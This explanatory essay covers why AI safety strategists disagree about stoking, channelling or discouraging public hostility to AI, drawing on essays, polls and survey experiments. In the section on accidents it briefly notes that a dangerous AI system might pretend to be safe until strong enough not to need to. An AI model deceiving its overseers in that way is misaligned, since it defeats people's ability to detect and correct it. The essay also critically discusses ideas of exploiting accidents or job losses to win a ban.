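# Why AI safety strategists disagree about encouraging broad public hostility to AI

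## What the disagreement is about and who takes part

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many researchers and campaigners believe it carries a catastrophic risk, meaning that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They generally want governments to slow or control frontier AI, but they disagree about how to get governments to act. Much of that disagreement concerns the general public.

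A large part of the public dislikes AI and the companies behind it, for reasons ranging from lost jobs and electricity bills to extinction. The term "public hostility" covers dislike on any of these grounds. Some safety strategists, the advocates of mobilization, want to raise or organize public alarm in order to slow frontier AI. The critics of mobilization share the concern about AI but expect mass alarm to do more harm than good. They predict poorly targeted laws and a movement that shifts to other causes, and some fear that the fight would end up speeding up the industry.

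Much of the argument is about salience, the weight that voters and politicians give an issue compared with others. A person may tell a pollster that AI frightens her and then vote on the price of groceries. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay posted to an AI safety forum, treats this gap between opinion and salience as the main obstacle, since Americans already had a poor view of AI but under 0.5% of them named computer technology as the country's most important problem. Its author wants to make AI more salient, while Anton Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, would rather keep salience low for as long as possible on questions where a slightly wrong law could be worse than no law.

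Leicht has made the fullest case against mobilization. According to Roots of Progress' profile *Anton Leicht*, he worked in German politics, lobbying and AI policy before writing about the politics of rapid technical change. He counts the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology, and advanced models that act unpredictably, among the most pressing risks. Another critical essay, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, argues that some activism raises the risk of extinction. Both camps judge public anger by its effect on catastrophic risk, though their members disagree about how high that risk is. Leicht concedes that people who think doom is very likely will accept any progress, however unreliable.

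### Four stances toward public hostility

People who argue about whether to "build a movement" often have different things in mind. Strategists can discourage public hostility to AI, leave it alone, channel what exists or stoke more of it, and an argument against one option may not apply to another.

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues for discouraging hostility. Its author says enmity can lead to conflict and then catastrophe, because people who expect that they will have to destroy each other search less hard for arrangements that suit both. The example is a public message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran of the AI safety field, told the US Secretary of War that AI company leaders would discard him if they could. The author asks readers to object gently when they see such talk. The criticism is aimed at activists' language rather than the public's wider dislike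 of AI, but the same reasoning would apply to campaigns that cast AI developers as villains. One reader replied that no compromise is possible with people who insist on building something likely to destroy the human race, and that such people simply are enemies.

On frontier safety, Leicht advises leaving public hostility to AI alone. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that politicians already respond to public support for AI regulation because they believe it arose by itself. If safety donors pay to organize that support, opponents can call it astroturf, a paid imitation of a grassroots movement, and politicians may then discount even the part that was genuine. Leicht still values public opinion, and names authentic public support as one of AI safety's two assets, along with its credibility among experts.

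Those who want to channel hostility start from people's existing grievances and try to direct them. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* urges safety advocates to go to town halls, unions and churches and look for common ground, such as worry about concentrated power. Felix de Simone, an organizing director at the campaign group PauseAI US, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a pause on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) is already popular, so his group's job is to turn that support into action.

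Stoking hostility means making more people hostile to AI, or making people more hostile. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, gradually came to support this. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), he predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would lead the public to treat AI research as evil. He declined to say whether that would be good, but later called for it outright. In the discussion headed *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, one reader found the strategy potentially sensible but pointed out that Miller had described AI as a project of liberals, which might persuade liberals to support it.

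Few people fit one stance neatly. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* proposes to harness existing dislike of AI and also to make job loss and surveillance more salient, which is channelling with some stoking. Leicht would keep frontier safety out of the public eye, but he thinks a political uproar over jobs is coming anyway and wants sound policies drafted in advance for politicians to pick up, which is also a form of channelling. Whether someone is "for" or "against" public anger therefore depends on the issue and on how the anger would be used.

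### The chain from alarm to frontier development

Mobilizing the public can reduce catastrophic risk only if four things happen in sequence. People must become alarmed about AI, and enough of them must vote, protest or call their representatives to make politicians care. Politicians must then pass rules, and those rules must change what frontier developers do.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper in favour of mobilizing the public, covers most of this route. It proposes campaigning on everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, to make AI a more prominent public concern. According to the summary *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, the next step is to create "policy demand", which helps make regulation possible. The argument stops there, but a safety strategist also has to show that the regulation would affect the training of more capable systems,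 because a law can satisfy an angry public without doing so.

There are doubts about each step from public alarm to political action, to policy, to frontier development. Alarm may change people's minds without leading them to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports tests in several countries in which political messages about AI and automation shifted people's policy preferences but reduced their engagement in political action. Leicht expects policy precision, meaning how closely a rule fits the danger it should reduce, to suffer when political action is turned into policy, because politicians will tie AI to whatever voters are already upset about. He also warns that heavy-handed rules can lead companies to use their best systems only in-house, where the public has less control over them.

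Miller's backlash would bypass part of the chain. He argued that if AI research became shameful, researchers would leave the field and investors and suppliers would withdraw, even without legislation. He thought this could slow AI more than formal regulation, though he also expected stigma to make regulation easier to pass. Hostility may also have effects outside the chain, such as provoking the industry to organize, damaging the standing of moderate advocates or encouraging violence, so a strategy that worked at every link could still do more harm than good.

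### From the pause letter to the 2026 elections

For years most AI safety advocates played what Transformer calls an inside game. They took jobs at AI companies, think tanks and government offices and argued for caution from there. The results included President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and several testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act.

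The first big appeal to the public rather than to insiders came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter made "pause" a familiar word in the debate, where it now means a halt or limit, usually conditional or international, on training more capable AI systems. Miller's prediction of a moral backlash followed in May, as an entry in a contest on the likelihood of AGI by 2043.

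By 2025 the inside game looked weaker. President Trump had rescinded Biden's order, and the EU was preparing to dilute and delay its act. In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups with more than $100 million, to back candidates friendly to the industry. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which became known for mathematical work on AI safety but was by then addressing the general public. In September he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for readers with no technical background.

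Leicht's essay against building a movement appeared on 3 September, about two weeks before the book. He saw the book, PauseAI's growing protests and new training schemes for organizers as signs of a funded push for a mass movement. He contrasted this push with a success from that summer, when 99 senators voted to strike a proposal for preemption, a federal law that bars US states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Leicht thought the opposition to preemption carried weight because nobody could show that a safety group had manufactured it. Advocates of a movement could instead conclude from the same vote that public opposition works and that there should be more of it.

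In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced a campaign for AI regulation, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each of several states (*FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign*, 2026). A month later, it helped bring faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organizations together in New Orleans behind a common declaration (Hardin, *Statement of shared principles on AI*, 2026).

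In April, attackers targeted the homes of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and of an Indianapolis councilman who had approved a data center. Days later, Jasmine Sun (2026) observed in *AI populism's warning shots* that AI was gaining salience among US voters faster than any other issue. She used the term "AI populism" for the view that AI is an elite project imposed on an unwilling public and should be resisted for that reason. People who hold this view care little whether a chatbot is useful to them.

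In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The same month, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon appeared at the same conference in Washington to call for restrictions on AI. In the US elections of November 2026, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by Gage's (2026) count in *The AI factions*. Leicht had predicted in ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* that politicians of both parties would enter 2027 convinced that they could not face another election without doing something about AI.

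### The people and groups involved

Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts American AI politics into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The dispute over public hostility is mainly within the AI Safety faction, whose members disagree about how far to ally with the two populist factions. Those factions mainly object to the power of the people who own AI.

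Among the advocates, PauseAI wants a pause on AGI. Its US branch accepts anyone who supports that demand, whatever their reason, and PauseAI does not allow members to break the law. MIRI's leaders want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, concentrates on raising awareness. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator brought ControlAI 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 together drew just over 8,000. A few activists target companies instead of governments. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because, he told Transformer, a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company.

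Humans First is harder to place, because it is a product of the mobilization strategy but only partly a voice for people who fear catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, incubated the group and lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Humans First opened to the public in March 2026 with a left wing and a right wing. In April it became a conservative organization under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran and Trump supporter. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Since then the group has put much of its effort into opposing data centers. Joe Allen, who helped create Humans First and left after the split, says he never believed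 AI would bring collective ruin.

The critics have no organization of comparable size. Leicht wants narrow groups that speak for a definite constituency, and his model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. On frontier safety, he wants industry and safety experts to strike compromises while few voters are paying attention, at least until the next presidential election. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, told Transformer he fears that in a broad alliance, passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem would overwhelm safety advocates, citing the dispute over data centers' water use as an example.

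Accelerationists, a third party to the disagreement, want AI developed as fast as possible with few rules and regard talk of extinction as overblown. Texas Public Radio lists the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as founders of Leading the Future, and describes a nationalist wing that fears losing a race with China. Advocates and critics of mobilization both oppose this camp, so warning against a mass movement does not make someone an accelerationist. Technology optimists do share the critics' complaint about groups that survey the public for whatever message will turn it against AI. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to this practice while expressing respect for people who sincerely fear extinction. Advocates do run such tests. The work behind *From Catastrophic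 to Concrete* included a trial of messages on 1,063 people to find out which AI risks would mobilize them most.

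## How public hostility is supposed to slow frontier AI

Public hostility can stop a training run only by influencing the people who control law, money, staff or chips. Advocates of mobilization differ on which of these people would act and why. Some hope legislators will act to keep their seats. Others hope that customers and investors will make reckless development expensive, or that researchers will leave a field their families are ashamed of.

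### Voters and legislators

Voters who threaten politicians with defeat would need to win a law that restricts the training of new systems. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), governments would need to ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing and gather AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor. They would also need to track new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and let rival states verify all of it. Without the research restrictions, a fixed limit would eventually allow dangerous models, because developers keep learning to get the same results from less computing. Estimates of the yearly reduction in computing range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60.

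Voters who are angry about their electricity bills have no particular reason to ask for any of this. The forum essay that named low salience as the main obstacle therefore describes a more modest role for voters, which its author calls friction. On this view, public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them. Backlash defeated Donald Trump's attempt to repeal Obamacare and helped to kill the Keystone XL pipeline extension. With AI, the friction would come from many small sources, such as city councils banning facial recognition, as San Francisco's and Boston's did, or state attorneys general opening investigations to please voters. Even measures that fail can have an effect, because a company that sees a hostile public will expect some politician with a precarious seat to run against it, and may spend more on safety, or at least on public relations.

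The weak point is that the friction may not slow frontier development. Bans on facial recognition, for example, restrict one use of AI but not the training of larger models. The essay suggests that friction over jobs and surveillance would probably also reduce existential risk, but gives no argument for this.

### The argument from power

Friction requires only that the public dislike AI, but other advocates want organized allies. Alex McCoy, then head of the left coalition at Humans First, and John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, make that case in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Sherman's organization tries to explain extinction risk to people outside the field.

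McCoy thinks safety advocates will never match the AI industry's money and political influence as long as they rely on persuasion, however good their arguments are. The record of the inside game gives him some support. California's Senate Bill 1047, which safety advocates backed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and protect whistleblowers. Frontier companies opposed even this, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

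Voters, customers, workers and investors have power over large companies, but fear of extinction will move few of them to use it. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found existential risk at the bottom of the public's list of AI concerns in every demographic group. When activists rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. McCoy therefore wants to ally AI safety with people who have grievances of their own, beginning with those AI has hurt most, because they will fight hardest. Sherman imagines an Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about new AI policies at work, a data center is going up behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman would take up all of these worries at once.

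Such an alliance needs something to keep it focused on frontier AI, and for McCoy that is a shared diagnosis. He calls lost jobs, surveillance and data centers symptoms of one problem, which is that unaccountable investors and executives want to concentrate enormous power in their companies. Someone who accepts that diagnosis has a reason to oppose superintelligence even if they have never read about it.

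Leicht objects that the alliance will trade away the one demand that matters, because its members care more about everything else. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever has organized will shape the result. This is a good reason for safety advocates to take part, but it does not show that a coalition whose members rank extinction last among their concerns would use its influence to limit training. The argument from power depends on the coalition doing so as much as on its size.

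### Customers, workers and investors

Public pressure can also reach companies directly. Sherman's phrase for this is "make unsafe AI bad for business." Customers would cancel subscriptions, employees would object or leave, and investors would sell. A company would then hold back a risky system because building it would cost more than it earned.

The forum essay describes two such mechanisms. One is a change in what the culture permits. In the early 1900s, American journalists found that attacking the big industrial trusts sold newspapers. Their reporting made readers angrier, which made it easier for Theodore Roosevelt to break up the trusts. According to the essay, whistleblowers depend on the public mood in a similar way. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, and Edward Snowden acted on conviction, but they also had reason to expect that people would listen. Jacob Coxon's public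 resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 fits this pattern, although he might have spoken out even if the public had been more contented.

The other mechanism is lip service. Companies like to appease the public, and the author believes people find it hard to keep saying one thing while doing another. BP began presenting itself as "Beyond Petroleum," and in 2018, after years of resistance, ExxonMobil published reports on its climate risks under investor pressure. The author grants that much of this was greenwashing, but argues that the alternative was no change, and that a company's public statements give activists and regulators something to hold it to.

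The oil companies are a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants a pause. Investors got a report from ExxonMobil, but the company could still pump as much oil as before. An AI company could likewise publish a thorough account of its risks and keep training larger models. The essay lists superficial safety work of this sort among the ways public anger could backfire, along with AI development moving out of public view.

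Barnett gives two further reasons for doubt. First, the people who lead AI companies tend to be those who believe most in the benefits of advanced AI, and they expect great personal rewards from it, so he expects them to lobby hard against restraint. They may also use their own systems to influence the public. He cites one case in which an AI company appears to have funded an AI-generated news site aimed at discrediting critics. Second, customers' leverage depends on their willingness to do without the product. As people come to rely on AI for work, medicine or companionship, a boycott that is merely inconvenient now could become a serious hardship, and more people may oppose restraint. However, Barnett thinks lost jobs and criminal misuse of AI could push opinion back toward restraint.

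### Moral stigma

Miller's case for a moral backlash began with the point that when AGI arrives depends on how hard the technical problem is and on how much talent, money and hardware people put into it. Forecasters usually treat the difficulty as the main unknown and assume the resources will keep growing, but Miller thought public hatred could cut them off.

He thought that hatred could build on the fear of artificial minds that novels and films had taught people since *Frankenstein*. A scandal would only need to connect this fear to a real product. He paid particular attention to unemployed lawyers, accountants and programmers, who are educated and politically active, often have savings, and would have time to organize.

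The AI industry would lose talent before other resources. Miller envisaged a stigma so strong that parents would disown AI researchers, spouses would leave them and landlords would refuse to rent to them. AI researchers have mostly been admired, so they are less used to hostility than scientists in fields such as behaviour genetics, who have faced it for decades. Miller expected most AI researchers to leave for well-paid work in cybersecurity or gaming.

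Investors would then withdraw, because moral disgust spreads by association. If the public came to see a laboratory as evil, the larger company that owned or backed it would look tainted too. Investors would sell the parent company's shares until it closed or sold the laboratory, or was taken over by buyers who would get rid of it. The laboratory's chipmakers, cloud providers, banks and law firms would be tainted in the same way. Legislation comes last in this account, just as horror at mustard gas preceded the bans on chemical weapons and disgust at human cloning preceded the laws against it. Miller thought laws alone would do little, since developers would evade them, but that if most people considered AGI evil, they would report anyone they suspected of building it.

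The argument about talent is the strongest. Barnett notes that still fairly few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so losing even some of them could matter. He also warns that restrictions on human researchers will do far less once AI systems can do AI research themselves, and the same must be true of stigma. The argument about money is weaker. Miller compared AI with weapons, tobacco and gambling, which many investors avoid, yet all three industries still raise capital. He considered whether contrarians would buy the shares cheaply and replied that they might face huge losses if the stigma lasted.

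He also wanted the stigma to be global because he thought international regulation was probably impossible without it. In his view, the United States and China both had to share the stigma. But in a 2024 Ipsos poll, 80% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI excited them, compared with 34% of Americans.

One reader largely agreed with Miller but worried about timing. Workers have bargaining power only while employers need them, and they might have too little time to use it between understanding that AI will replace them and AI being able to do so. Miller replied that the main challenge would be to create enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone got hurt. The reader doubted that anyone could calibrate the stigma.

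One reader of the forum essay on anti-AI sentiment objected that most members of an online accelerationist community had joined because they were irritated by ignorant attacks on AI, mainly over art. Many people who are hostile to AI also believe that companies invented the idea of AGI to sell products, and they are unlikely to demand protection from something they think isn't real. The essay's author replied that the community had only about 13,000 members, too few to suggest a large effect, but agreed that spreading the idea that AI is useless would be bad.

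### Accidents as a source of alarm

Campaigners struggle to make people fear something that has not happened yet. An accident would remove that difficulty, and some philosophers have proposed planning for one. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Progress might stall for technical reasons, humanity might ban research into more capable systems, AI systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

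They estimate the risk of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance of success arrives at a 66% risk of destruction. Raising the chance of a ban to 30%, with the other figures unchanged, would lower that risk to 51%.

They see three obstacles to a ban. People do not agree that AI is an existential threat, governments and companies badly want what it offers, and each developer expects its rivals to continue if it stops. On the first, they quote an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that industry accepted unprofitable demands in the world wars because it understood there was an emergency. With AI, he said at the time, there was only "a line on a graph" that a few people believed in. He was discussing how states get industries to comply, but the remark suggests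 he expected a visible danger to move companies more than a forecast would.

Accidents could weaken the first obstacle by convincing people that AI is dangerous. They could also weaken the third, because rival governments that want to cooperate need something obvious to agree on, and an accident might give them that by drawing attention to the capability that caused the harm.

It is less clear which accidents would do this. Small ones are likely but easy to ignore, while one large enough to shock the world is less likely and might be too large to recover from. AI must clearly be the cause, and the fault must be hard to blame on an operator or fix with an adjustment. Cappelen and colleagues think a near miss might be enough, and they mention that people who want a ban might fake an accident. They point out that the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. But cars kill more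 than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and no government has responded with a general ban on cars or polluting devices.

The paper argues that preventing accidents can make a later catastrophe more likely. Suppose that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, there might have been a ban. The paper therefore recommends "accident leveraging," which means making any given accident more likely to lead to a ban. Advocates would blame the whole industry instead of one careless company. They might also have reason to prefer rules that make developers pay for harm afterwards over licences that try to prevent it.

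In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take a related idea further by imagining a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher, which will make the fall worse, so a kind onlooker should refuse. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail, and failures grow worse as systems become more powerful, then a safety measure that only postpones the first failure does harm. They present this as a puzzle with a highly implausible conclusion, and it loses much of its force for anyone who thinks failure is avoidable.

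Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object to relying on accidents to win support for a ban. They doubt that it is ethical to significantly increase the likelihood of serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may turn out to be unnecessary. They also doubt that accidents would win that support. If a malfunction kills a few people, the companies can call it a glitch and promise to fix it. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous system might pretend to be safe until it is strong enough not to need to.

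In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne denied that they support causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. They want more effort to go into what happens after an accident, when campaigners can use it to get policy passed. This is a fair defence of drafting a bill in advance and having a coalition ready to push for it, but a weaker defence of choosing liability over licensing, since they write in their own paper that liability rules are less likely to prevent accidents.

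### Job losses instead of accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on mass unemployment. Job losses are harder to dismiss as a glitch, and unions already know how to organize people who lose their jobs. The losses would have to come quickly, because if automation is gradual, governments can quiet dissent with small concessions, and workers who lose their jobs may blame themselves for failing to retrain. The uncomfortable implication is that people who want a ban might in the short run support faster automation and oppose relief such as a universal basic income.

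The two philosophers call this strategy "ethically dubious," though less so than relying on accidents, because most people accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They also say it could raise catastrophic risk, since mass unemployment could create more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power and increase the danger of war. Nobody can credibly lead workers against a process they helped to speed up, so one part of the AI safety community would have to encourage automation while another organized the workers it harmed. The philosophers leave open whether anyone could keep this arrangement secret. Exposure could badly damage a movement that depends on the trust of angry workers.

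Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before it has taken many jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that frontier models need enormous investment and that investors want profits along the way. Companies therefore have to sell each generation of products to pay for the next, which should spread automation before the most dangerous systems exist.

Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest that led to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who fought the new machinery, failed to stop it. The closest to a success is a New Jersey law, still in force, that bans drivers from pumping their own petrol and grew partly out of worries about automation. Unrest in one country also tends to have little effect on policy in others. Discontented American workers have little influence over Chinese policy, and a country that bans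 AI alone gives an economic lead to those that do not. Faster automation would also make economies depend on AI sooner, which would make a ban harder to impose. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure whether the extra public support would make up for that.

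## Whether raising the alarm makes people act politically

Most Americans think AI is bad for society, and most think it is developing too fast, but fewer than half of voters call it very important to their vote. Pollsters measure these attitudes with separate questions, and advocates of mobilization depend most on how much AI matters to people's votes.

### Disliking AI, wanting it slowed and voting on it

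In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Strong views were nearly all negative, with 17% calling it extremely bad and 2% extremely good. But 50% said AI was good for them personally, and 49% said it was bad. Some people evidently think AI harms society but find it useful themselves, so they are unlikely to join a boycott.

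Fear of AI is also widespread. In Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, which covered 1,221 adults in April 2026, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. Only corrupt officials and a new world war frightened more people. Gazzetta's Greek report on the survey, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, presents this as AI's first appearance in the top ten. But the researchers had never asked specifically about AI before, so the ranking does not show that the fear has grown.

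A majority also wants AI development to slow down. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research organization NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast," 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast." Choosing that answer is a weaker position than supporting a pause, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want companies to test their products for longer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September, likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

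AI ranks lower when voters are asked about it alongside other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that, before the congressional elections of November 2026, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That put it eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. The economy came first with 84%. Voters could call any number of issues very important, and majorities did so for eight, so the 44% probably includes many people who voted on something else. The figure of under 0.5% came from a much more demanding question, which asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The two numbers are therefore compatible, and comparing them cannot show how fast salience has risen. On the eve of the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns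 Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described another AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to reward. The Los Angeles Times reported that few Americans think either party handles AI better, although 67% disapprove of Trump's handling of it. In the Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Democratic voters called AI very important, compared with 34% of Republican voters.

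Data centers are the exception, because people's dislike of them already extends to the politicians who support them. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building data centers nearby, while 8% like them. Even among Republican voters, dislike is about three times as common as approval. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) had already reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed such construction near them, 48% of them strongly. A candidate can respond to this opposition without having any view on superintelligence. These polls still rely on people predicting their own behaviour, unlike exit polls.

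The gap between concern and priority exists in Europe too. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, yet people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

### Which messages people find most compelling

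Seismic then tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 it surveyed 1,063 Americans online and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

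Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children scored almost as high, and their scores varied least, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and those about existential risk ranked last.

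The researchers write in their abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics," but their detailed results show that it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among respondents aged 18 to 24. Each theme's average also depended on only three messages. One odd line about an AI therapist pulled the mental health score down from roughly zero, and poor wording could have lowered existential risk's score in the same way, although the researchers found that themes mattered more than presentation.

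The theme of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction did better than extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The researchers suspect that international tensions raised its score. Even so, the result suggests that people respond to some messages about mass death, provided they can picture the cause.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fare badly. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations on messages about AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced opinion and policy. They respond that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the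 bombing of cities in the Second World War.

A larger limitation of the test is that respondents had to choose among the messages, so it shows which ones they preferred but not whether any would lead to action. Seismic's own focus groups give reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Many people may also see job loss as something that will happen to others. In the Ipsos poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, but Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried about technology making their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

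### Whether a message makes people more willing to sign

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports a larger survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, run between 10 October and 4 November 2024. A control group of 3,304 read nothing. Everyone else read a short statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, while the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and benefits flowing to "tech tycoons." A balanced version said that either could happen. Each ended with a promise of policies to match, and participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

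The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and invited participants to give two arguments in their own words. They also asked which of nine policies people favoured and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which mirrored the three statements. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or subtracted.

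| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, applies only to the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a campaigner would say, had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. Given the margin of error, its true effect could be anything from a fall of about two points to a rise of about three. Critics of mobilization therefore cannot use the experiment to show that alarm puts people off acting. The experiment gives advocates little encouragement either, because the pessimistic statement noticeably increased support for government action but did not clearly make people more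 willing to ask for it.

The pessimistic statement did raise willingness to sign in some groups, by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among those outside work, education and training. The researchers looked at many subgroups, so one or two such results could be chance. But in Seismic's test, too, people over 65 with adult children reacted most strongly to messages about jobs and children. In polls, by contrast, Americans under 30 are the most hostile to AI. Ipsos found that 65% of them thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The people who dislike AI most may therefore not be the easiest for a campaign to persuade to act.

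Almost 43% of the sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3%, or 320 people, did so when they received the link at the end of the survey. The researchers could not tell which statement those 320 had read. They point out that 3% of the American population would still be 6.8 million signatures, though people who have just spent time on a survey about AI are more likely to sign. When the team questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. A single reading may understate what a campaign could achieve by repeating its message for months.

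### Why the results seem to conflict

Seismic concluded that messages about jobs have high potential to mobilize people, but the other team concluded that political messages about AI reduce mobilization. Most of the conflict arises because Seismic compared messages with one another, while the three-country experiment compared each message with no message. A warning about jobs can mobilize people more than a warning about extinction does and still leave them no more willing to sign a petition than if they had read nothing.

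The form of the messages may explain some of the rest. In the three-country experiment, a politician promised to deal with the problem, so some readers may have felt they no longer needed to act. Campaigners usually say that nothing will happen unless people act, but the experiment did not test whether this difference matters. Campaigners also rarely use balanced messages, which lowered willingness to sign the most.

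Geography explains less of the difference between the two studies. Seismic tested only Americans, but in the other study the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign most among Americans, by 5.1 points each. The falls in Germany and Italy were smaller and not statistically significant. The pessimistic statement raised Americans' willingness to sign by 2.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers found no significant differences among the three countries. The year between the two studies could matter more, since AI became much more prominent in that time.

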